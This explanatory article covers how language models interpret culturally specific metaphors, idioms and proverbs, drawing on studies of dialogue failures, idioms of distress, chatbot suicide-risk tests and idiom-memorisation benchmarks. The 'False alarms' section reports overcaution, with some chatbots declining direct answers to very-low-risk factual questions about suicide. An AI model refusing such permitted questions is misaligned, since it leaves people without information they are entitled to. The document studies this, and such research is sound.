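# Metaphors, proverbs and idioms in dialogue agents: how language models handle culturally specific figurative speech

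## Figurative expressions and the cultural knowledge behind them

A dialogue agent is a computer system that converses with people. Most dialogue agents today are large language models, which learn the patterns of language from very large amounts of text and are then trained further to reply to messages. People write to these agents much as they write to one another, complaining that a landlord is a snake, asking what to do now that they have spilled the beans, or remarking that one swallow does not make a summer. In figurative expressions like these, the speaker means something other than what the words literally say. Understanding them requires knowing the language and often a good deal about the people who speak it.

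### Metaphor, simile, idiom and proverb

In a metaphor, a speaker talks about one thing as if it were another ("my landlord is a snake"). A simile makes the comparison openly, with a word such as "like" or "as" ("my landlord is like a snake"). An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning a hearer cannot fully predict from its words, such as "kick the bucket", which means to die. A proverb is a fixed, traditional saying that states a general lesson, which the speaker applies to the situation at hand. Somebody who says "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" on meeting a colleague's argumentative son means that the son resembles his parent.

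Scholars have had the most trouble defining proverbs. In *What Goes Around Comes Around*, Lau, Tokofsky and Winick (2004) review definitions from antiquity onwards and find agreement on only a few points. Proverbs are short and traditional, they express what a culture holds to be true, and they sum up recurring social situations. The critic Kenneth Burke called them "strategies for dealing with situations", and Lau and her co-editors explain how this works. A speaker sees a friend hesitating over a job offer, recognises a familiar kind of situation, and remembers a proverb for it ("He who hesitates is lost"). The speaker says it to present the friend's problem as an example of a general one, and if this works, the friend hears the proverb as advice.

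*Semiotic and Semantic Aspects of the Proverb* (Grzybek, 2021) also draws on the Estonian folklorist Arvo Krikmann to distinguish idioms from proverbs by their logical form. "Spill the beans" is incomplete until someone specifies who spilled them. In logical notation it amounts to "there is some x such that P(x)", where x might be Peter. A proverb is already a complete, general statement, "for every x, if P(x), then Q(x)". Phrases such as "put the cart before the horse" fall in between, because they relate two things as a proverb does but still need a subject. The hearer of a proverb must therefore also work out which case the general rule applies to.

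Some proverbs are meant literally. Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023), in *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?*, contrast the proverb about the apple not falling far from the tree with "An apple a day keeps the doctor away", which recommends eating apples. Bartlett Jere Whiting's definition of a proverb, which appears in *The Wit of One, and the Wisdom of Many*, allows for sayings that make sense both literally and figuratively, though Whiting thought that most make sense in only one way.

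Two further distinctions apply to all these kinds. A figure is conventional if speakers already know it, and novel if they must work it out. "Wasting time" is a metaphor so conventional that few people notice it, while "my inbox is a leaking boat" is novel, or nearly so. The other distinction concerns compositionality, the degree to which a hearer can infer a phrase's meaning from its words. Linguists call a phrase transparent if its meaning is easy to infer this way, and opaque if it is hard. Many idioms are partly transparent and partly opaque. Someone who has learned "spill the beans" can easily see the spilling as letting something out and the beans as the secret, but few people would infer the meaning from the words alone.

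An idiom's transparency also depends on the listener. In *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Attia, Diab and Solorio (2026) draw on the linguists Dmitrij Dobrovol'skij and Elisabeth Piirainen to point out that an idiom can have a clear structure and still be opaque to an outsider. The outsider understands every word and how the words fit together, but misses the meaning that any member of the community would understand.

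### From the words to the meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of how hearers understand figurative speech. "My landlord is a snake" is literally false, but the hearer assumes that the speaker is trying to cooperate and looks for something the speaker could sensibly have meant. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later objected that hearers need not start with the literal meaning. In their view, people settle on the first interpretation that is relevant enough to be worth the effort, sometimes without considering the literal one at all. Experiments on proverbs have not settled which account is right, partly because, as Grzybek complains, many did not control for how well people already knew the proverb.

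On either account, the hearer draws on the literal sense of the words, the situation in which they come up, and the speaker's purpose in saying them, which may be to warn, console, tease or win an argument. The hearer also draws on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that speakers take each other to share.

The folklorist Peter Seitel distinguished the situation a proverb depicts, the situation the speaker applies it to, and the situation in which the speaker says it. The last two can differ, as when two people use a proverb about someone who is not in the room. Applying a proverb is an analogy, A : B :: C : D, in which A and B belong to the depicted situation and C and D to the real one it is applied to. Grzybek put the proverb's general lesson, p : q, in the middle, which gives A : B :: p : q :: C : D. The hearer uses this relation, which both situations share, to get from the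 depicted situation to the real one.

An Egyptian proverb from *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which tested language models on Arabic and English figurative expressions, shows where this can fail. The proverb, "Don't sell water in the village of water-sellers", means "don't try to outsmart the experts". (The Arabic word translated as "village", *hara*, can also mean a quarter of a town.) A colleague might quote it when a trainee, one week into a job at a bakery, explains to the head baker how to knead dough. Here A is the would-be seller, B is the water-sellers' village, C is the trainee and D is the baker. The lesson, p : q, relates someone with a little skill to people with a lot of it.

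Anyone who knows Arabic or has a translation can understand the literal instruction about where not to sell water. Hearers miss the point when they lack the common ground behind it. Water-sellers in Egypt used to live together and carry water from the Nile to sell in other neighbourhoods, and newcomers to the trade sometimes mistakenly offered water in the one place that had plenty. A hearer who knows this can see that the act is obviously foolish, but to one who doesn't, the water-sellers' quarter is just an odd place name, and without a clear relation between A and B there is nothing to apply to the bakery.

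Such a hearer might still reasonably guess that the proverb is business advice about staying out of a crowded market. The history even supports that reading, because it explains an oversupply, whereas the proverb is about expertise. To connect the two, a hearer needs some familiarity with how Egyptians use the saying. Egyptians have had plenty of chances to learn this usage. A popular song from 1966 is about the water-sellers' quarter, and a 2013 performance of it on the television contest *Arab Idol* had passed 132 million views on YouTube by August 2025.

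The situation can help the hearer understand the proverb. Someone who has just watched the trainee lecture the baker has already seen C and D and can work back from them to the lesson. They still have to work out the speaker's purpose and, with it, the connotation, which is the approval, disapproval or other attitude that an expression carries beyond its meaning. The murmured proverb is a tease among friends but closer to a reprimand when it comes from the bakery's owner. A dialogue agent often has less context than anyone in the bakery. If the trainee types in the proverb that evening and asks only what it means, the agent doesn't know what happened there.

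### How badly guesses can go

Even a clever reader may be unable to recover a proverb's meaning from its text alone. In *On Denotative Indefiniteness of Proverbs*, Krikmann (1974) argued that the text by itself has only a "semantic potential", a range of things it could mean, and that definite meanings appear only when somebody uses it.

His main example is the Estonian proverb "An empty sack cannot stand upright". Estonian collectors had written down about thirty explanations from people who knew it. Most said either that a hungry man cannot work or that a lie or an empty boast comes to light. None gave the reading he thought most of his contemporaries would accept, that a stupid or inefficient person cannot hold on to a high position gained by luck or favour. He also listed other things that emptiness might stand for (hunger, illness, poverty, a lie) and other things that falling over might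 stand for, and combined them. Common sense ruled out some of the combinations but left a great many.

The sample is small and comes from collectors' notes rather than recorded conversation. But the result still counts against relying on inference, because the people guessing were Estonians who already knew the language and much of the culture. Krikmann's other case is the advice to treat a dog bite with the hair of the dog that bit you. An outsider might take it to mean that whoever does the damage should repair it. In several European languages it is mostly a joke about having a drink to cure a hangover, and Krikmann found that in Russian it could also be meant literally, as a magical remedy.

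### Why culture enters at all

Some figurative language is easy to understand across cultures because it draws on experiences people share, such as feeling warmth when someone holds them or looking up at things bigger than they are. Cognitive linguists since George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) have traced many everyday metaphors to experience of this sort. Shared experience only partly helps a speaker of one language guess the metaphors of another, and Zoltán Kövecses's work explains why. As Attia, Diab and Solorio summarise it, even metaphors that start from shared bodily experience develop differently from one speech community to the next, and different versions become conventional.

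Proverbs depend more heavily on culture. Attia, Diab and Solorio credit the proverb scholar Wolfgang Mieder with the view that a proverb gets its force much more from a community's shared experience than from the composition of its words. That experience varies in obvious ways. Liu and colleagues, who collected proverbs in six languages, found milk, cheese and yogurt in several of them but not in Chinese, which has dragons and phoenixes instead. In English, the apple doesn't fall far from the tree; in Indonesian, bamboo shoots are never far from the clump; and in Chinese, a rat's son knows how to dig holes. These proverbs are easy cases because they teach much the same lesson about children and parents, and an English speaker could probably work out the bamboo one. The water-sellers example is harder because it relies on a local experience.

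Sometimes people share an image but disagree about what is good in it. "A rolling stone gathers no moss" warns against drifting if moss stands for something worth having, such as money or a settled place in the world, but it recommends keeping on the move if moss is what grows on things that have stopped moving. The wording doesn't settle which reading is right, and Grzybek uses the example to argue that the meaning of the whole proverb determines what the moss stands for, not the other way round. *Myth and Language* reports that half the freshmen at one American university took the proverb as a warning against staying put, and connects this with a society in which a fifth of the population moved house every year. The figure for the freshmen is hearsay, but it is plausible that people who admire mobility would take the proverb as praise of it.

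### What this asks of a dialogue agent

Language models learn figurative expressions and the cultural knowledge behind them from text. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. An expression that appears thousands of times, in use and in dictionaries, has a strong effect on the model, while one that people mostly say aloud, in a dialect they seldom write, has little or none. Low-resource languages, which have little digital text available for training, are therefore at a disadvantage from the start. When Liu and colleagues tested BLOOMZ, LLaMA-2 and other open models of the time, the models' knowledge of proverbs was heavily skewed towards English and Chinese. Those models are now several generations old, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't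 show how current systems perform. More text may not entirely solve the problem, because people writing for their own community leave their common ground unstated.

For a dialogue agent, cultural adaptation means interpreting the user's expression, judging which conventions apply, and replying appropriately. Liu and colleagues' collection includes the Indonesian proverb "The rice has become porridge". In their example, the speaker has admitted a mistake at work and tried to explain it, but the boss has imposed a penalty anyway. To interpret the proverb, the agent must understand that porridge cannot be turned back into rice and that the speaker considers the matter closed.

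The language of a message doesn't always show which cultural conventions apply, since a user writing in English may be translating a proverb from memory. Liu and colleagues point out that people can share a language without sharing common ground, as when communities within one country have different cultures, or when someone has learned a second language's grammar but not its conventions. Even two native English speakers may understand the rolling stone proverb differently.

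A fitting reply requires both of the other abilities and more. The person with the porridge has said that nothing more can be done, so a brisk list of ways to appeal the penalty would not suit their mood, even from an agent that could define the proverb correctly. Answering with another proverb is riskier still. In the Egyptian television comedy *Nelly and Sherihan* (2016), which Attia, Diab and Solorio describe, the wealthy and westernised Nelly keeps getting Egyptian proverbs wrong and dismisses every correction with "whatever", while her working-class cousin uses the same sayings with ease. The joke works because the audience can tell at once from a misplaced proverb how far removed Nelly is from the people she is talking to.

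## What happens to a conversation when figurative speech is misread

A misread figure of speech usually shows up in the reply. *Investigating Robustness of Dialog Models to Popular Figurative Language Constructs* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from the dialogue models of the time. In one, a speaker plans to meet an admirer and make him "face the music", and GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, replies "let's rock and roll". When the researchers replaced the idiom with a plain statement that the admirer must bear the consequences of his actions, the reply became "let's meet", which is still a weak answer but is no longer about music. In another example, a speaker complains that a cousin is driving them up the wall, and GPT-2 replies that it is a good driver.

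### How often it happened and how much it hurt

To find out how common such trouble was, Jhamtani and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of English conversations on everyday subjects such as travel and health. Two graduate students, both native speakers, marked the figurative utterances in the 1,000 test conversations. Nearly all were idioms or metaphors, in roughly equal numbers. Figurative language appeared in only 2.2% of utterances but in 13.1% of conversations.

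Conversations in the test set have 6.74 utterances on average. If each utterance has a 2.2% chance of being figurative, about 14% of conversations contain at least one figurative utterance (1 − 0.978^6.74). The share of conversations matters more to a user than the share of utterances, because a dialogue model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and a misread figurative utterance near the beginning can spoil every reply after it.

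The researchers then compared five models: a version of GPT-2 further trained on DailyDialog and four older kinds of neural network. Crowd workers rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | All conversations | Conversations with figures | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.28 | 2.71 | 17% |
| HRED | 2.35 | 2.12 | 10% |
| CVAE | 2.30 | 1.77 | 23% |
| Seq2Seq | 2.15 | 1.87 | 13% |
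| Dual encoder | 1.70 | 1.40 | 18% |

Every model did worse on the figurative conversations, though not equally. Seq2Seq was behind CVAE overall but ahead of it on these conversations. Jhamtani and colleagues suspect this is because Seq2Seq often gave generic replies with little regard to the context, so figurative language in that context would affect its replies less.

Conversations with figurative language might also be harder for some other reason. To test this, the two students wrote literal versions of the figurative utterances, and the researchers gave GPT-2 the same conversations with the literal wording. Its ratings rose by 12.1% when the figurative language had been in the last utterance, and by 13.7% when it could be anywhere in the conversation. A related model, GPT, gained 17.2% and 19.5% in the same two cases on PersonaChat, a second and chattier collection. The paraphrases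 may be clearer in other ways too, but these gains are still good evidence that the figurative language itself caused much of the trouble.

### Repairing the input with a dictionary

Jhamtani and colleagues also tried a three-step fix that changed only the models' input.

1. Detect the figure. For idioms, a program searched each utterance for any of 2,048 common ones, including variants such as "behind her back". For metaphors, the researchers trained a classifier on a hand-labelled collection of texts and kept only the utterances to which it gave a probability above 90%.
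2. Look it up. They turned Wiktionary, the dictionary that volunteers write online, into a list of 17,743 phrases, each with a gloss (a short plain statement of what it means). They stripped out labels such as "archaic" and added the different forms a phrase can take.
3. Substitute the gloss for the phrase and pass the result to the dialogue model. Someone "between jobs" became "unemployed".

On DailyDialog, replacing figurative language with literal wording raised GPT-2's ratings by 13.7% when the figurative language was in the last utterance and by 7.7% when it was anywhere in the conversation. On PersonaChat, the gain was under half a percent. The researchers had already noticed that literal wording, which tends to be more formal, fit poorly with PersonaChat's short, casual messages.

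The program's main weakness was in detecting figurative speech. It flagged 22.5% of the utterances in DailyDialog, about ten times the share that the students had marked, yet it found only 31% of the ones they had marked. It could fail on novel metaphors at every step. "My inbox is a leaking boat" is in no list of idioms, a classifier trained on other kinds of text may miss it, and even if the classifier catches it, Wiktionary has no entry to substitute. The program also missed sarcasm and hyperbole (deliberate exaggeration), because neither has a fixed form to look up.

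### What has changed since

These results come from GPT-2, a 2019 model, and are now out of date. "Face the music" appears so often in current models' training data that they hardly need a definition of it, although researchers still supply definitions of rarer expressions in the prompt. With a familiar idiom, a current model may even make the opposite mistake and interpret the words figuratively when the speaker meant them literally. Tests have changed accordingly. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses short dialogues that end in an idiom to test whether models can tell if it is meant figuratively or literally.

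A more serious failure occurs when a model understands what a user has said, and even mentions it in its written reasoning, but still replies as if nothing were wrong. If the user is talking about a noisy cousin, they can rephrase or give up, and little is lost. The harm is much greater when the user is in distress, and people in distress often don't say so plainly.

### Idioms of distress

The anthropologist Mark Nichter introduced the term "idioms of distress" in 1981 for the ways members of a culture show one another that they are suffering. He had worked with Havik Brahmin women in South India who had few chances to talk about their feelings outside the household and often expressed distress through bodily complaints. The term is broader than "idiom" in linguistics. It covers aches, heavy drinking and spirit possession as well as phrases, many of which are figurative.

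*Dusukasi—The Heart That Cries* describes how women in rural Mali who were pregnant or had recently given birth expressed distress in Bambara. Their expressions form a scale in which difficulties (*gèlèya*) lead over time to pain (*tôôrô*), too much pain leads to worry (*hamin*), and long experience of both can end in *dusukasi*, a crying heart. A listener who took "my heart is crying" as a poetic way to say "I'm sad" would understand the metaphor but miss how far along the scale the speaker was.

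Other idioms of distress mislead because they sound physical or ordinary. Punjabis in Bedford, England, spoke of a "sinking heart", which *Culture, Ageing and the Construction of Pain* explains as both a sensation in the chest and a distress linked to longing and absent relatives. A doctor with Western training might hear only the physical symptom. "Thinking too much" hardly sounds figurative, but *"Thinking a Lot" Among the Khwe of South Africa* notes that over 130 studies around the world have reported it and that the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists it under its Shona name, *kufungisisa*.

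Some of these idioms are also signs of danger. In Puerto Rico, Peter Guarnaccia and colleagues found that people who had had an *ataque de nervios* ("attack of nerves") had about six times the odds of suicidal thoughts compared with those who hadn't. A dialogue agent would badly misread a mention of an *ataque* if it responded with tips for staying calm before an exam.

These studies are about people and their doctors. Tests of chatbots focus mainly on suicide and on English, so they don't show how well an agent would handle an expression like "a crying heart".

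### Figurative is not the same as indirect

People can hint at suicide without using a figure of speech. *TherapyProbe* (2026), which used simulated users to look for chatbot failures, describes a pattern in which a chatbot recognises a direct statement of suicidal intent but misses "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared". That sentence is almost literal, and is hard to interpret because of what the speaker leaves out. Figurative speech about suicide can also be explicit. *FigSIM* (2026), a collection of memes about suicide, includes one in which a mother slaps tape over a leaking water tank. The image is a metaphor, but its meaning is clear because the leak is labelled as the writer admitting to being suicidal.

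*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 1,308 messages that imply suicidal thoughts without stating them. A language model wrote the messages based on patterns from psychology, such as a tendency to associate oneself with death or to treat a single failure as proof of being a total failure. The researchers added a realistic trouble, such as a factory closure, and replaced direct mentions of death with something more oblique, such as staring at a blank screen. They kept a message only if two annotators both saw suicidal thoughts in it.

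GPT-4 graded the models' replies. To count as suitable, a reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, offer more than general reassurance, and encourage them to turn to other people or a professional. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave suitable replies 85.7% of the time. The other seven models ranged from 35.8% (Llama 3.1 70B) to 64.1% (a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama). Replies that scored below 60 out of 100 counted as harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest share of these, at 20.3%.

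The researchers repeated the test with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the conversation, saying that the person had been expressing "existential concerns" and asking for a careful response. Harmful replies became rarer for seven of the eight models, but suitable replies also became rarer for six. DeepSeek-R1's share of suitable replies fell from 60.8% to 34.3%. These figures suggest that a vague warning made most models both safer and less helpful, although Li and colleagues conclude that models do better with a warning.

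These scores are an imperfect measure of understanding. A model may notice the danger and reply badly, or write something kind and sensible without having noticed anything. The test is also a poor measure of how models handle figurative language in particular, because its messages mix imagery with plain understatement and have no literal versions for the kind of comparison that Jhamtani and colleagues made with "face the music". All eight models are also old now.

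### Noticing a risk and doing something about it

Newer tests use whole conversations instead of single messages. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the mental-health company Spring Health, called Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health. One language model plays the user, following one of 100 personas, of which 30 have a high risk of suicide, 30 medium, 30 low and 10 none. The chatbot under test replies, and another model then judges the conversation by working through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept within the proper limits of an AI. Belli and colleagues ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.

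An automated judge is only useful if clinicians would agree with it. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked this on an earlier version, with ten personas and 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and their consensus.

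The judge gave its harshest rating, "High Potential for Harm", 98 times, never for failing to notice possible risk. The chatbots mostly noticed that something was wrong, but in half of the conversations they never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. Another 50 of the harshest ratings were for failing to guide the user properly to human help.

That result may make them look better than they are, because the simulated users weren't reliably evasive. Bentley and colleagues meant some to be open and others guarded, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time.

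*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had more control over this and tested much newer models. It used 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3. Clinicians wrote the 106 underlying scenarios, and GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenager. When the teenager gave only indirect signs of suicide risk, the chatbots failed to respond properly in 52% of cases. A system prompt that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and put safety first left this figure at 52%, although it cut failures over emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. Indirectness can't be the whole explanation, however, because failures to respond to self-harm were even more common, at close to 75%.

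Many chatbots write out their reasoning before they reply, and Mock and colleagues used another model to read it. The chatbots recognized a worrying detail as a safety concern less often when a teenager had disclosed less. They did so in their reasoning 89% of the time after a full disclosure, 79% after a partial one, and 69% at the opening of the conversation. But they almost never overlooked the detail altogether. At the opening, they left it out of their reasoning in 1% of cases and mentioned it without connecting it to any risk in 30%.

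Replies often failed even when the model recognized the risk. The failure rate was 66% when the reasoning missed the risk, 58% when it identified the risk but didn't plan everything the situation called for, and 14% when the plan was complete. Sometimes the reasoning identified the risk but deliberately postponed a step, nearly always because the teenager had already refused help. The percentages are approximate, because written reasoning may omit some of what shapes a reply and the cases in which a model identified the risk may have been easier. They suggest that better reading of hints would fix only part of the problem.

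Unlike the two simulations, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations. It found 69 user messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, among them "I don't want to be here anymore". The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Slingshot AI, studied 20,000 conversations with the company's mental-health chatbot, Ash. One user had invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, with black meaning "intensely thinking of it" and red "about to do it". When the user later mentioned only the shapes and colours, the system's separate safety classifier did not react. Only this user and the chatbot shared the code, and its meaning could be found only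 in what the user had said earlier, so no dictionary or cultural knowledge could have helped.

### False alarms

The opposite mistake is to treat harmless exaggeration as an emergency, for example by giving a crisis line number to somebody who writes that their commute is killing them. Researchers have measured false alarms in general much better than those caused by exaggeration. VERA-MH penalises a chatbot that flags risk in a clearly benign context, but it rates the error "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm", much less serious than missing a real risk.

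Stamatis and colleagues give the most concrete numbers. Their rules for identifying risk excluded hyperbole such as "this is killing me". In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found 6 with real signs of suicide risk or self-harm. An automated judge flagged all 6, along with 5 others. It correctly cleared 99.2% of the harmless conversations, but because nearly all the conversations were harmless, almost half of its alarms were false. These false alarms caused little trouble because the flags went to clinicians for review, but a chatbot that reacted the same way in its replies would interrupt users.

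Some chatbots tend to avoid the whole subject of suicide. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation study in which Gemini was less likely than ChatGPT or Claude to answer questions about suicide directly, whatever the risk. Stamatis and colleagues repeated the test on newer models. For questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, three GPT-5 models gave a direct answer every time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.5% of the time, and Ash about 5%. These results reflect caution about a topic, however, and a model that responds normally to "killing me" could still refuse a factual question about suicide rates.

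One way to avoid false alarms is to have a model check explicitly for exaggeration. The detector in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) checks, among other things, whether a post's language is "metaphorical/exaggerated". Treating the two as one category is risky, because exaggeration is often a reason to worry less, but a metaphor may be the only way someone can bring themselves to say what they mean. The detector's separate check for suicidal intent helps reduce this risk.

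False alarms may also do more harm than the scoring rules assume. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had gone to a chatbot for comfort or advice. Their most common reason was not wanting to burden other people. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate to crisis services. Following that preference could be dangerous. But a person who already worries about being a burden, and who gets a hotline number in response to a figure of speech, may well choose their words more carefully the next time, making real danger harder to recognize.

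## Recalling a fixed expression or working out its meaning

A language model can interpret a figurative expression in two ways. If the phrase appeared often enough in its training text, the model can recall the meaning, much as a person who grew up with "kick the bucket" understands it without thinking of buckets. Otherwise, it has to infer a meaning from the words and the situation, as with a new metaphor like "my inbox is a leaking boat".

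Inference works for phrases missing from the model's training data, but it can produce a reasonable answer that no speaker of the language would accept, like the guess that the water-sellers proverb is advice about crowded markets. A correct reply looks much the same whether the model recalled the meaning or inferred it, so researchers have had to find indirect ways to tell which it did.

### The completion test

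The usual test for recall is to remove the last word of a phrase and see whether the model restores it. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) sets out when this test is fair. A model trained on English but not on the phrase "crying over spilt milk" might complete "crying over spilt" with "wine" or "water". If a model produces "milk", the phrase was probably in its training data.

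That conclusion holds only if the missing word is the one correct continuation in any normal context and the model needs the whole phrase to find it. "Break a" fails the first condition, because people break windows and promises as well as legs. "It's raining cats and" fails the second, because a model that had never seen the saying could guess "dogs" from "cats" alone. Haviv and her co-authors removed such cases and every idiom of fewer than four words, which together made up more than half of their collection. Two versions of GPT-2 completed 45% and 48% of the 814 English idioms that remained.

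Language models process text in successive layers, and the researchers also checked which next word a model favoured after each one. When a model completed an idiom correctly, the right word became its top choice in the earlier layers, and the word's probability rose steeply near the final layer. Disabling parts of the early layers damaged recall, but disabling parts of the later ones did not.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, found a similar pattern for meaning. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", which can continue figuratively ("old" or "sick") or literally ("angry"). Disabling one component of the second layer cut the combined probability of the figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of the literal ones by 0.16. The same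 change had much less effect when "die" replaced the idiom. In this model, the early layers retrieve the figurative meaning of a familiar idiom, and later layers adjust it if the context favors the literal reading. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) also places this retrieval in the early layers, and identifies components that become active for many different idioms.

A model that passes the completion test has stored a string of words, which is only indirect evidence that it knows what they mean. Liu and colleagues, who used the test on proverbs, had to assume that proverbs rarely appear in training text without usage or explanation that shows their meaning. That is plausible for "no pain, no gain", which has its own page in Wiktionary, but less so for a saying that appears online only in a list with no explanation.

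A model's failure to recite a phrase is even harder to interpret. The model may still recognise the phrase, as people do with song lyrics they can't recite, or it may have learned it in a slightly different form. The wording of the request also matters. Liu and colleagues tried five wordings and counted a proverb as memorised if any of them worked.

### Reciting a proverb and understanding it

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the same models understood proverbs. Their collection, MAPS (Multicultural Proverbs and Sayings), contains 2,313 proverbs in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Chinese and Indonesian, each used in a short conversation. The model chooses between two interpretations of what the speaker means. In one item, a speaker tells someone who missed a promotion but got a raise that "half a loaf is better than none", and the model must decide whether the speaker means that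 the raise is better than nothing or worth nothing.

GPT-3.5 wrote the first drafts of the conversations but had a lot of trouble with figurative proverbs. Native speakers rewrote every conversation in four of the languages and about four-fifths of them in German and Indonesian.

The mT0 models could recite few proverbs but were the best at choosing the correct meaning of a proverb. Individual models did only modestly better on proverbs they had memorised. In English, LLaMA-2 13B chose the right meaning for 80% of the proverbs it had memorised and 75% of the others, and the largest mT0 model did so for 86% and 84%. In Chinese, mT0 did very slightly worse on the proverbs it had memorised.

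One likely reason is that the conversation contains strong clues to the meaning. A person who says they "at least" got a raise probably doesn't think it is worthless, and a model can infer that without knowing the proverb about the loaf. Other results from the same study suggest that some correct answers involved little understanding. Most of the models that had done well did badly when asked what the speaker did *not* mean. Some models also scored above chance in several languages when they saw the two options without a question.

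Liu and colleagues then looked for a "culture gap". They translated the Chinese items into English by machine, corrected the translations by hand, and replaced names such as XiaoMing with names such as Michael. They defined the gap as

culture gap = |A(translated) − max(A(Chinese), A(English))|

where A is a model's accuracy on the corrected translations, the original Chinese items and the English proverbs respectively. If a model understood speakers from both cultures equally well, the gap would be zero. It was 5.7 percentage points for the largest mT0 model and 19.4 for LLaMA-2 13B.

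This definition probably exaggerates the gap. Both models did best on the English items, which are different proverbs and may be easier. On the same Chinese proverbs, mT0's accuracy fell from about 82% to 79% after translation, a difference of 11 answers out of 334. LLaMA-2, which was close to guessing in Chinese, rose from about 54% to 59%. So there is some evidence that a proverb loses something even in a careful translation, but the effect is much smaller than in the headline figures.

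The models are also old, and MAPS soon became too easy. In *Comparative Study of Multilingual Idioms and Similes in Large Language Models*, Khoshtab, Namazifard and colleagues (2024) ran it on newer models and added a Persian set. Qwen2-72B averaged 94% with no examples in the prompt, scoring 98% in English and Chinese and 90% in Bengali. The test may have been easy partly because the wrong answers were easy to rule out. When the researchers replaced a wrong answer with the idiom's literal meaning in 60 of the Persian items, GPT-4o mini got four more of them wrong.

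### A harder test in six languages

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) built a much larger and stricter test. Their dataset, MIDAS, has 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. They took most of them from dictionaries and counted proverbs and slang as idioms. Each question asks for the meaning of an idiom given without context, and a program builds the five answer options as follows.

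1. It converts the wording and the meaning of every idiom into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar.
2. It ranks the meanings of all the other idioms by how closely they resemble the wording of the target idiom, and ranks them again by how closely they resemble its meaning.
3. It discards the closest 1% in each ranking, because some of those could also be correct answers.
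4. It takes the next two meanings from each ranking as the four distractors, or wrong options.

A model that relies on the idiom's individual words may choose a meaning that merely resembles them, and a model that has learned the idiom's meaning only vaguely must reject two options close to the correct one. The test presents each question three times, with the correct answer in a different position each time, and gives credit only if the model is right all three times. Random guessing would succeed on about one question in 125, and always choosing the first option would never succeed.

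| Language | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-32B | Aya-Expanse-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 90% | 84% | 82% |
| German | 88% | 84% | 74% | 72% |
| Chinese | 91% | 96% | 93% | 75% |
| Korean | 73% | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Arabic | 73% | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| Turkish | 72% | 63% | 40% | 49% |

All four models did better in English, German and Chinese than in the other three languages. GPT-4o did best in four of the six languages, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, both from Chinese companies, beat it in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3 also beat it in Arabic.

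### Understanding idioms that a model can't complete

Kim and colleagues also gave the models the completion test, using filters much like those of Haviv and colleagues. They then compared each model's accuracy on equal numbers of idioms it had and hadn't completed. These are the results for GPT-4o.

| Language | Idioms completed | Accuracy on completed idioms | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
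| English | 67% | 96% | 90% |
| German | 50% | 92% | 86% |
| Chinese | 70% | 93% | 80% |
| Korean | 26% | 83% | 73% |
| Arabic | 27% | 81% | 74% |
| Turkish | 35% | 86% | 72% |

Every model in every language scored higher on the idioms it could complete than on those it couldn't, by between 4 and 16 points. Memorisation may not fully explain this gap. The idioms a model can complete are probably more common, so its training data will also have contained more explanations of them and more examples of their use.

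GPT-4o completed only 26% of the Korean idioms, but it chose the right meaning for 73% of a sample of those it had failed to complete. The completion rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many idioms a model understands.

GPT-4o's failure to produce the last word doesn't prove that it had nothing stored and worked out the rest from their words, although Kim and colleagues do argue that models combine memory with reasoning. The model may have seen a Korean idiom too few times to recite it but often enough to recognise its definition among five. Such partial knowledge helps more in a multiple-choice test than in dialogue, where a user who asks what an idiom means doesn't supply five options.

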